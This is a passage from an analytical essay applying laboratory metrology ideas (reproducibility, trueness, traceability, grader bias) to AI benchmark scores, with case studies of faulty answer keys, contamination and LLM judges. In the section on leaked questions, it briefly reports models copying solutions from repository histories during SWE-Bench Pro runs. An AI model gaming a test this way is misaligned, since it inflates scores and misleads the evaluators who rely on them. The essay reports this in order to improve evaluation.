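### Why three teams are not enough

An SD from three scores is only a rough indication. If the teams' scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval is about 0.5 to 5.5 points for the corrected SD of 0.9 and about 1.8 to 21 for the original 3.4, so the two overlap widely. ISO's 1994 edition described 8 to 15 laboratories as a common choice and warned that estimates from about five could be far from the true values.

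The lower figure may also understate how much teams disagree in general. The three institutes met every week and looked for mistakes because their scores disagreed. They would not have noticed a mistake that moved all three scores in the same direction. Teams that never meet would probably not have fixed their bugs, so the original 3.4 may be a better estimate for them.

The network held two more exercises in 2025, but they hardly improve the estimate. In February, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The July exercise tested agents. Singapore ran the main tests for the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while other members translated tasks and checked the agents' behaviour in their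 own languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the evaluations for the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the members' roles in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. The paper is about who has authority over evaluations, but this division of work also limits what the exercises can show about reproducibility. If one institute runs the model and eight others examine the output, the exercise produces one measurement with many graders. Estimating the variance between teams would require all nine to run the model themselves.

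The July exercise removed one source of random error. In some of the original tasks, a language model simulated the agent's tools and could give a different response each time. Seah and colleagues replaced the simulated tools with tools written by hand, so that agents working in different languages would face the same conditions.

### Noise or a different measurand

On SQuAD 2.0, the three scores were even further apart than the first GSM8K results. The institutes had varied their prompts on purpose, and nobody had made a mistake. The UK gave basic instructions with no examples, and Singapore gave basic instructions with four. The American team gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this benchmark. The resulting SD of 4.7 points counts as poor reproducibility only if the three teams were measuring the same thing.

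The 4.7 points do not count as a measure of reproducibility under ISO's standard, which assumes that everyone measures the identical item in exactly the same way. The standard's 1994 edition adds that, in many technical situations, the method alone defines the quantity being measured. On this view, "F1 with basic instructions and no examples" and "F1 with refined instructions and step-by-step reasoning" are different measurands. JCGM's broader definition of reproducibility allows the procedures to differ if the report states how, so the 4.7 points could count under it.

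Neither view works if applied to every change of set-up. If each change created a new measurand, teams with different set-ups could never disagree, and Singapore's 89.9% would be a correct measurement of how the model scores with a faulty answer-reading program. Treating every change as noise would mean that a team that deliberately gave an agent more memory had only added scatter to the results.

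Whether the spread between prompts counts as uncertainty depends on what the score is meant to measure. If a report gives Llama 3.1 405B an F1 of 78 on SQuAD 2.0 without mentioning a prompt, readers will take the score to hold for any sensible prompt, so the spread belongs in the uncertainty. If the report instead gives 73.3 for basic instructions without examples, the prompt is part of the measurand, and the other two scores are not evidence against it. If a safety institute wants to know the best performance anyone could get from the model, 82.7 is the most informative of the three scores, and averaging it with the others would only lower the estimate.

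Anthropic proposes that evaluators find a range within which more memory changes scores by no more than random error, and set resource limits there. This is sensible, but a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and a team that makes only a few runs will find almost any range acceptable. It would be safer to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, then make enough runs to rule out a difference of that size. Zhu and Zhang similarly decided, before comparing days, that a difference in agreement below 3 percentage points would count as no effect of the day.

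Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change to the benchmark requires new runs. If the maintainers change the tasks, the prompts or the agent's resources, the first number goes up and evaluators have to run their agents again. If only the grader changes, the second number goes up and evaluators can regrade the work they already have. The new resource limits were therefore enough on their own to require the move from version 3 to version 4, and a model's scores on the two versions are not repeat measurements of the same quantity.

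## Whether a benchmark score has a true value to be close to

After the three institutes debugged their GSM8K tests, their scores agreed to within 1.6 points. That is good reproducibility, but it doesn't establish that the scores were right. Judging their trueness requires a true value to compare them with, and a benchmark score may not have one.

The main argument against extending trueness to benchmark scores runs as follows:

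1. Trueness is closeness to a value that does not depend on the procedure under test.
2. A single question often has such a value. A computer can check a proof, and a historian can verify a date.
3. A model's "reasoning ability" has no such value, because nobody has an independent and better way to measure it.
4. Trueness therefore applies to a model's answers but not to its scores.

The conclusion goes too far, because a score is the share of questions a model answers correctly, not an ability. If every question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the benchmark, the number the model gets right doesn't depend on the benchmark either. The argument works only against people who read the score as a measurement of reasoning. Many do, according to Kearns (2026), who finds in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers often report benchmark results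 as if they were the same thing as general capabilities.

Welty and colleagues reached a similar position on benchmarks built from human ratings. Where no true value exists, they proposed measuring validity, the extent to which scores represent what they are meant to represent. They took the idea from psychology because metrology has no term for it.

### Questions without a fixed answer

The claim that single questions have correct answers is plainly right for 17 × 23, which is 391 whoever marks it, but less clear for some standard test questions. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, gives the example of continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The expected answer is 21, because each number is the sum of the two before it. But infinitely many formulas produce the same seven numbers and then a different eighth,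 so 21 is correct only by the convention of choosing the simplest rule. The word pairs in WS353 have no correct similarity rating, except where a word is paired with itself.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a recorded answer. A language model acted as judge for at least some of the grading in 17.1%, and human ratings were used for at least some of it in 13.0%. Exact matching shows that the key contains one answer, but not that anyone could confirm that answer independently. It still seems fair to assume that answers can be confirmed independently in mathematics, programming and much factual knowledge, and to doubt this for matters of judgement.

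### How laboratories fix a reference value

A laboratory result is traceable if an unbroken series of calibrations connects it to a reference. The series often starts with a metrology institute establishing the purity of a substance, then weighing and dissolving some of it to make a solution of known concentration. A reference procedure calibrated with this solution assigns a value to a material made from human plasma. A manufacturer uses that material to assign values to its own calibrators, and a hospital uses those to calibrate its analyser. Each step adds some uncertainty, but the assigned values ultimately come from weighing a pure substance, independently of the hospital's analyser.

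Many substances in blood have no such chain, so ISO 17511 (ISO, 2020), the standard on traceability for medical tests, distinguishes six cases. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) explains them.

| What fixes the value | Linked to SI units? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A pure reference material and a reference procedure | Yes | Creatinine, a marker of kidney function |
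| A reference procedure that defines the quantity | Yes | The activity of an enzyme |
| A reference procedure with one particular calibrator | Yes | HbA1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar |
| An international calibrator with an agreed value | No | Some complex hormones |
| An international harmonisation protocol | No | TSH, a hormone that controls the thyroid gland, under a plan described below |
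| The manufacturer's own material | No | Tests with no shared reference |

According to JCTLM (2021), the international committee on traceability in laboratory medicine, laboratories should link their results to SI units (such as the kilogram and the mole) whenever possible. In practice they often can't, and *Calibration* reports that complete traceability chains are still not common in clinical laboratories. Of 29 Spanish programmes that send test samples to laboratories, only one had both commutable material and target values from a reference method (*Spanish society of laboratory medicine external quality assurance programmes*).

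Doctors use anti-Müllerian hormone levels to calculate the dose of a fertility drug, but *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* describes the origins of the nanogram unit used to measure the hormone as unclear. Manufacturers have carried the unit over from one test to the next by measuring the same blood samples with both. Laboratories therefore don't always have a true value to compare their results with, so the lack of one for a benchmark would not by itself rule out the comparison between the two fields.

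### Quantities that a procedure defines

Enzyme activity is the best counterexample to the argument that scores cannot have trueness. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, and a laboratory measures its activity by how much substance it converts per second. This rate depends on the temperature and the reagents, so an enzyme has no single activity independent of the conditions. Theodorsson explains that the reference procedure is part of the quantity's definition. The procedure has to specify the equipment, reagents, reaction conditions and calculation in enough detail for any qualified laboratory to reproduce it.

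A hospital's analyser can be biased even though the reference value depends on a procedure, because that procedure is not the one under test. If the reference procedure gives 48 units for a blood sample and the analyser averages 52, the bias is +4 units.

A benchmark could work in the same way. Its maintainers would specify the questions, prompt, length limit, answer extraction and grader, and a careful reference run would give a value that other teams could check theirs against. It would then be meaningful to talk about the trueness of a score. The three institutes had no such specification for GSM8K, but one could in principle be written.

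This answer doesn't extend to reasoning ability. A laboratory reports the activity of a liver enzyme and leaves the doctor to infer liver damage. Similarly, the reference run would show whether "96.2% on GSM8K under this protocol" is right, but not whether the model is good at mathematical reasoning.

### Agreement without a true value

Laboratories can also make results agree when no reference procedure exists. Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2014), in *A Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function*, tested this approach alongside ordinary standardisation. Eight manufacturers measured the hormones free thyroxine and TSH in blood samples from patients. Free thyroxine, the small part of the main thyroid hormone that is not bound to proteins, has a reference procedure, which separates the free hormone and measures it by mass spectrometry. TSH has no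 such procedure. It is a mixture of molecules with slightly different sugar chains, and the committee considered a reference procedure unlikely in the near future, so it used the average of all the TSH tests, adjusted for outliers, as the target.

| | Free thyroxine | TSH |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Reference procedure | Average of all the tests |
| Number of tests | 13 | 14 |
| Patient samples | 74 | 94 |
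| Median bias in the middle range | −24% | −2% |
| Lowest and highest bias in the middle range | −42% and −14% | −23% and +11% |
| Variation between tests before recalibration | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| Variation between tests after recalibration | 3.4% | 5.9% |

Recalibration brought the results closer together for both hormones. If the TSH tests agreed, one upper limit could serve all patients. Doctors often discuss a limit of 4.5 mIU/L for adults, but a sample at that level would give about 3.5 on the lowest-reading test and 5.0 on the highest. Manufacturers had still not achieved this agreement in 2023, according to *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)* (Van Uytfanghe, Ehrenkranz and colleagues, 2023).

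The typical bias of the TSH tests, −2%, had to be close to zero because their target was their own average, so it doesn't show that the tests were nearly right. The free thyroxine tests varied among themselves about as much as the TSH tests did, yet all 13 read too low in the middle range. For one sample, two tests gave 10.5 and 15.8 pmol/L, and both would have given about 19 after recalibration against the reference procedure. If the committee had used the average of the free thyroxine tests as the target, it would have made them agree on a value roughly a quarter too low.

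ISO has a separate standard for harmonisation, under which the agreed protocol is the highest reference for the quantity. Laboratories sometimes replace such a protocol with something better. The committee had to develop its reference procedure for free thyroxine from scratch. *Measurement uncertainty of ISO 17511:2020 compliant and globally standardized PT/INR test results* (van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed reference system for a common blood-clotting test.

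Benchmarks can be harmonised too, but the attempts so far rest on very few shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares two versions of a test from the research organisation METR. The test is used to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50% success. Only seven models had results on both versions. When the estimate doubled on the old version, it rose by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6), so multiplying the old results by a constant would not convert them correctly. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% departure from such a conversion would take about 31 shared models.

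Costa also compared MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six models. A constant shift described the relation between the scores well on a logit scale (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers), but not in plain percentages. The two tests also differ in content and the number of answer options, so a conversion between them may not preserve what either measures.

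### The expected score as a true value

Another reply to the argument is that a score already has an exact true value, namely the model's expected score on these questions under these settings. Costa's general formula for a benchmark result helps to test this reply. In simplified form it is

score = h(θ; protocol, budget, grader) + ε

Here θ is the model's ability, which may have several dimensions, and ε is the random error. The function h describes how a benchmark turns ability into a score, given the prompt, the compute budget and the grader. Averaging over very many runs removes ε and leaves the expected score, h(θ; protocol, budget, grader).

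If we define the true value as this expected score, systematic error is always zero, because it is the long-run average minus the true value and both are now the expected score. Only precision is left to check. In the earlier example with 200 questions, the standard error would be 1.6 points after one run and 0.16 after a hundred.

This makes trueness too easy to achieve. If a multiple-choice benchmark had a random answer key, a model would still have an expected score on it, probably near 25% with four options per question. Repeated runs would estimate that score without bias, so the benchmark would count as true in this sense even though it would be useless.

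Checking trueness becomes worthwhile again if the definition of the true value includes something outside the runs. If the true value is the expected score under a written protocol, a team that departs from the protocol can get a biased result, as Singapore did with its first GSM8K score. If the true value is the expected score with an error-free answer key, mistakes in the actual key can bias the result.

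The formula also shows why neither definition provides a true value for reasoning. A laboratory analyser also has a function like h, which turns a concentration into a signal. The laboratory can find this function by measuring calibrators of known concentration. Calibrating a benchmark in the same way would require several models with known amounts of reasoning ability, and no such models exist. Statistical methods like NIST's mixed model can estimate θ from the answers, but the researchers choose the zero and the unit of that scale, and nothing outside the answers confirms that θ is reasoning.

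### Success at real work

A benchmark could instead measure a real-world outcome, such as how often a model completes a paid job to the client's satisfaction. This outcome doesn't depend on the benchmark, so it meets the requirement for an independent value. Saxon and colleagues recommend a similar approach, replacing general metrics with tests for particular uses.

The relation between a score and such an outcome is usually one of prediction, not trueness. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a reasoning benchmark, and correctly complete 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the tax returns that clients give them. As a measurement of success at tax returns, the score is 40 points too high, but it predicts that success perfectly for these five models, because subtracting 40 gives each model's completion rate. If a sixth model then scores 95% but completes only 35% of the returns,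 the prediction of 55% has failed, even if the score was measured without error.

Freiesleben uses a similar case to explain criterion validity, the requirement that a score correlate strongly with the outcome it stands in for. Correlation is a weaker requirement than trueness, as the 40-point gap shows, but it may be enough for a company choosing between models.

Trueness would apply directly if the benchmark's tasks were a fair sample of real tax returns and the grader applied the clients' standards. The score would then estimate the success rate on real returns (generalized accuracy, in NIST's terms). Few benchmarks come close to meeting these conditions. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

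### What each side has to concede

Whether a score can be biased depends on what someone claims it measures.

| Claimed quantity | Where the reference value comes from | Can the score be biased? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score with the benchmark's own key and grader | The average of the same runs | No, by definition |
| Score under a written protocol | A separate reference run | Yes |
| Share of questions answered correctly | Independently checked answers | Yes |
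| Success rate at a kind of work | Observed outcomes | Yes, if the tasks are a fair sample of the work; otherwise the error is one of prediction |
| Reasoning ability | Nothing at present | The question has no clear meaning |

The three middle rows support the analogy, and the last row counts against it. Opponents of the analogy also have to accept that laboratories report many results with no better support than a careful benchmark could have. Its defenders have to accept that agreement among benchmarks cannot reveal an error that all of them share.

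Evaluators can avoid much of the dispute by stating in advance what quantity they claim to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks them to document whether a benchmark measures the quantity of interest directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts an outcome. The network, a group of government institutes, organised the GSM8K comparison under an earlier name. Its paper also warns that automatic grading can draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score.

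### Good measurements of poor markers

A measurement can be unbiased and still not help answer the question that prompted it. Reverse T3 is an inactive product of thyroid hormone, and laboratories can measure it by mass spectrometry. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues found no evidence for using it to guide thyroid treatment, although popular articles recommend this, and they advise against measuring it outside a few rare conditions. Better calibration wouldn't change their advice, because even an accurate result has not been shown to help guide treatment.

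TSH is the opposite case. It has no reference procedure, yet Van Uytfanghe and colleagues consider it the best single marker for confirming primary thyroid disease. When thyroid hormone falls even slightly, a healthy pituitary gland releases much more TSH, so TSH reveals small changes. If the pituitary itself is diseased, a patient may lack thyroid hormone without the expected rise in TSH, and even a perfect TSH measurement could falsely reassure the doctor.

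For benchmarks too, bias concerns whether a score is the right number for what the benchmark measures, while construct validity concerns whether the benchmark measures the ability people care about. A test that is valid for humans can also be invalid for language models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers, which give such models trouble.

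Bean and colleagues' review shows how often benchmark designers deal with this issue. They began with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 experts selected and coded the final 445.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability or behaviour they set out to measure | 78.2% |
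| Used a contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages also have some measurement error. Two experts independently coded 46 of the papers and achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond chance (a kappa of 0.52). The sample ends in 2024 and covers conference papers, so it may not describe the benchmarks that companies now publicise most. Even so, nearly half of the papers offered no evidence that their benchmark measured what its name suggested.

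Researchers disagree about what would count as such evidence. Freiesleben compares three accounts from the philosophy of psychology. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exists inside the test-taker and causes the scores. Reasoning would then have a true value even if nobody could measure it, which is how JCGM regards true values in physics. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can show that language models have such an ability, because researchers who study their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition.

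Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben considers this too vague about what the test measures. He prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, in which an ability gets its meaning from its expected relations to other abilities. In humans, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but be largely independent of emotional intelligence. If models' scores don't follow this pattern, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

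Borsboom objects that no correlation, however strong, proves that a test measures the intended thing. A strong correlation also doesn't mean that tests give the same values. In the thyroid study, each TSH test had a correlation of at least 0.995 with the average of all the tests, but one of them read 21% to 33% below that average. Freiesleben replies that if an ability does cause the scores, the expected correlations should appear, so checking for them can at least expose a bad test.

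Kearns found a problem with using correlations among many benchmarks to make up for the unreliability of any one. When Kearns applied the standard method for studying human abilities to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant common factor appeared to be mostly model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so scores on benchmarks of quite different abilities can rise and fall together.

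Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with some measurement error. It removed the dominant factor and predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that reduces scores to a few common components but ignores measurement error. This is useful evidence that the estimated abilities generalise, but Kearns checked the predictions against other benchmarks, which may share the same faults.

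## Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and biased graders

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95% on every run, while a model that has memorised the key will score 100%, even though 5% of its answers are wrong. Both models' scores have an SD of zero, but evaluators will rank the worse model first however many times they repeat the runs.

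When 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, weaker models lose fewer points than stronger ones. A model that is right on 60% of the questions loses about 3 points, because it would have earned marks on only 60% of the faulty entries. A model that guesses among four options loses nothing on average, because it is as likely to match a wrong entry as a correct one. A faulty key therefore narrows the gaps between models. A model can score above 95% only by giving some of the same wrong answers that are in the key.

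### Audits of answer keys

The tests in a coding benchmark can wrongly reject a program that works. OpenAI tried to remove such tests when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of the 500. OpenAI picked these because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

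- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.
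- The other 7 had various faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited; it did not audit the other 362. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure progress. Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs on this benchmark had an SD of at most 1.8 points, which does not reflect an error of this size.

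Epoch AI now labels the benchmark SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated its error rate at 5–10%, or 25 to 50 tasks.

Since o3 usually passed the 362 unaudited tasks, few of them can have tests that are much too strict. They could easily have tests that are too lenient, which an audit of failures won't find. METR (2026) checked for lenient tests by asking four maintainers, from three of the benchmark's twelve software projects, to review repairs that had passed the tests. It reported that the maintainers would not merge many of them. A maintainer may also reject a working repair because it is badly written, so not every rejection means that the tests were too lenient.

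OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

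Here some errors clearly raised scores and others lowered them. The engineers named lenient tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Another 24.7% had other faults, most of which make a task unfairly hard to pass. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%, yet the best models had reached 80.3%. These models must have met some requirements that the descriptions omitted or misstated, either by guessing correctly from the surrounding code or because they had memorized the solution.

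Answer keys for factual questions can be much better than this. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) audited their own benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the awards a film won. They checked 481 answers against the Wikipedia tables they came from and found 8 errors, most of them caused by ambiguous questions.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | ListQA |
|---|---|---|---|
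| Questions | 500 | 731 | 9,045 |
| Questions audited | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 flagged by a filter | 481 spread across topics and question types |
| Faulty questions found | 82 | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 8 |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% | 1.7% (95% interval 0.8% to 3.2%) |

Correcting ListQA's answer key would barely change models' scores. The best model without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5%. If it does as well on the faulty questions as on the rest, a corrected key would add about 0.6 points. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, is 1.5 points behind and was tested on the same faulty questions, so their order would probably stay the same.

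The audit checked the answer key against the source used to write it, so it would miss errors in that source. If a Wikipedia table leaves out an award, a model that lists the award loses marks, and the auditor agrees with the key. A laboratory would have the same problem if it checked a calibrator against the batch it was made from.

However carefully auditors work, rechecking only the questions a model failed can raise its score but never lower it. A random sample of all questions can reveal errors in both directions. Suppose a model is marked right on 440 of 500 questions, a score of 88%. Auditors recheck the 60 failures and find that the model was right on 20 of them, which raises the score to 92%. If 10 of the 440 answers marked right were actually wrong, the correct score would be 90%. The audit would then have turned a score that was 2 points too low into one that is 2 points too high.

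### Leaked questions

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Most errors in an answer key affect every model tested, so they partly cancel when evaluators compare two models. Contamination doesn't cancel, because it depends on what each company put in its training data.

If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions, and would otherwise have a chance p of answering each one correctly, the leak adds c × (1 − p) to its expected score. If two models would both score 70% but one has memorised the answers to a tenth of the questions, that model's expected score is 73%. Comparing the models question by question doesn't remove this lead, and more runs only make it look more significant. The same leak would add 6 points to the expected score of a model that would otherwise score 40%.

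Contamination can improve repeatability. A model gives a memorised answer nearly every time, so the within-question variance on leaked questions falls towards zero. An evaluator who treats a small run-to-run SD as a sign of quality would therefore favour models that have memorised more of the questions.

The closest thing in a clinical laboratory is interference, for example from fat in the serum. The analyser may measure its controls correctly and still give wrong results for patients whose samples are affected.

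SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects, which many companies use as training data. OpenAI first noticed this leakage in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. According to the model's written reasoning, this parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, and hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

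Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark, which is a rough measure of contamination. The figure may be too high, because the model could have guessed a few of the hidden requirements. It may instead be too low, because having seen a solution also helps with ordinary tasks, where a pass doesn't look suspicious.

OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about every task, using up to 15 turns per task to draw out details. All three, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the description for certain tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how many points it added to each model's score. A model that fails to recite a solution may still have learned from it.

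Contamination can raise a score, and strict tests can lower it. A model that has memorized the name `get_annotation` may also have repaired the program properly, in which case its pass is correct. A model that has never seen the solution can write an equally good repair and fail because it used a different name. The contaminated model's score on such a task is more accurate, but the comparison between the two models is wrong.

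Answers can also leak during the test itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Evaluators can prevent this kind of leak more easily than they can remove a solution from a model's training. Epoch AI, for instance, deletes all changes made after the bug was reported and cuts off network access.

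In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) recommends that leaderboards publish a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. This would help most when comparing models. If one model leads another by 5 points on all the questions but ties with it on the clean ones, the lead probably comes from the faulty or leaked questions. It is more difficult to interpret a single model's lower score on the clean questions, because those questions may be harder.

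### Repeatable graders that are wrong

ListQA uses a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to decide whether each item in a list is correct. The score is an F1, which combines the share of the tested model's items that are correct with the share of all correct items that it listed. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had the grader mark the same answers from three models five times, and each model's highest and lowest scores differed by at most 0.17 points out of 100. LiveMCPBench's grader rewrites its criteria on every run and is less stable.

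They also had people grade 3,313 list items from three other models, none of which was in the repeatability test.

| Model | F1 from human graders | F1 from the model grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 32.8 | −2.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 16.4 | 15.0 | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.4 | 34.6 | −2.8 |

The grader was too strict with all three models, and this bias was 8 to 16 times the largest difference between repeated gradings. Repeating the grading would not have revealed it, however many times it was done. The bias is small enough for most purposes, but it differs slightly between models. If the 0.7-point difference in bias between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 held on the whole benchmark, it would account for almost half of the 1.5-point difference between their scores.

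Grading the answers again with a different model is a better test than repeating the grading with the same one. When three other models graded the same answers from Claude Opus 4.6, the four graders' scores ranged from 34.5 to 36.2, about ten times the spread of repeated gradings. Changing the grader still can't reveal an error that all four share.

The ListQA grader was repeatable and nearly right, but Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found graders that were repeatable and badly biased. They tested 21 language models on judging which of two answers was better, and showed most pairs in both orders. A judge without a position bias would then pick the answer shown first half the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But its choices were 0.192 away from an even split, so it picked the answer in one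 position about 69% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but a broken laboratory test that always turns positive is also perfectly repeatable. High repeatability doesn't imply bias either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had a repeatability of 0.977 and a position bias of only 0.038.

Agreement with human graders is a better check, although the usual figures need careful interpretation. On one set of comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. That rate explains only part of the gap, because it would give a kappa of 0.77. The 84.9% also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of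 the rest.

A grader may also be stable because it misses changes that matter. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures whether judges keep their verdict after changes that shouldn't matter and whether they alter it after changes in meaning. At settings where the judges scored 0.945 for stability, they scored only 0.319 for sensitivity to meaning. They usually detected when a claim was widened to cover more cases, but mostly missed when it was made more definite.

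Software can make graders look more repeatable than they are. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same grading requests several times, 99.8% of the repeat replies were identical because the service had stored the original replies and resent them. Anand noticed only because the replies carried identification codes. Without them, the graders would have seemed to have almost no random error.

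### Correcting for a grader's known errors

Evaluators can correct a score for the grader's mistakes if they know its sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and its specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects). Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let t be the true share of right answers. The grader accepts t × sensitivity of the answers correctly, and (1 − t) × (1 − specificity) of them by mistake. The observed rate is the sum:

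observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain t gives

observed rate = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for t gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 marks 57.5% of a model's answers correct, the true rate is (0.575 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.375 / 0.75, or 50%. The grader mentioned earlier, which gets one verdict in ten wrong and so turns a true rate of 60% into a measured 58%, has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90.

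The bias of such a grader depends on the model it grades, so subtracting a constant won't correct it.

| True share of right answers | Share the grader accepts | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | +20 points |
| 50% | 57.5% | +7.5 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 points |

This grader overstates the scores of weak models and slightly understates those of very good ones. It also shrinks every difference between models to three quarters of its true size, so a lead of 10 points appears as 7.5. That factor is the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J.

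The correction fails when J is zero, because the grader then accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the observed rate is the same however many of the model's answers are right. When J is small but not zero, the formula still gives a result, but dividing by J magnifies every error. If the observed rate has a standard error of 2 points, the corrected rate has one of 2.7 points at J = 0.75 and 20 points at J = 0.1. The formula can also give impossible results. For the grader in the example, an observed rate of 15% gives a corrected rate of −7%, a sign of chance error or a wrong value for the specificity.

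Evaluators estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of hand-graded answers, which adds uncertainty to the corrected rate. Suppose they estimated the sensitivity of 0.95 from 100 right answers and the specificity of 0.80 from 100 wrong ones. The standard errors of these estimates are 2.2 and 4 percentage points. An error of one point in either estimate shifts the corrected rate by about two thirds of a point, so the two standard errors together give the corrected rate of 50% a standard error of about 3 points. Evaluators can reduce this error by grading more answers by hand, but not by rerunning the benchmark.

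### Estimating the error rates without an answer key

Hand-grading is expensive, so some researchers try to estimate a grader's error rates from its repeated verdicts. Zhang and Martinez (2025) studied this approach at Google in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. Their method uses the same quantities as the formula above but estimates them all together.

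A grader that judges the same answers repeatedly should accept some on most tries and reject the rest on most tries. If its mistakes are independent from one try to the next, the occasional verdicts that differ from the majority for each group of answers show how often it errs.

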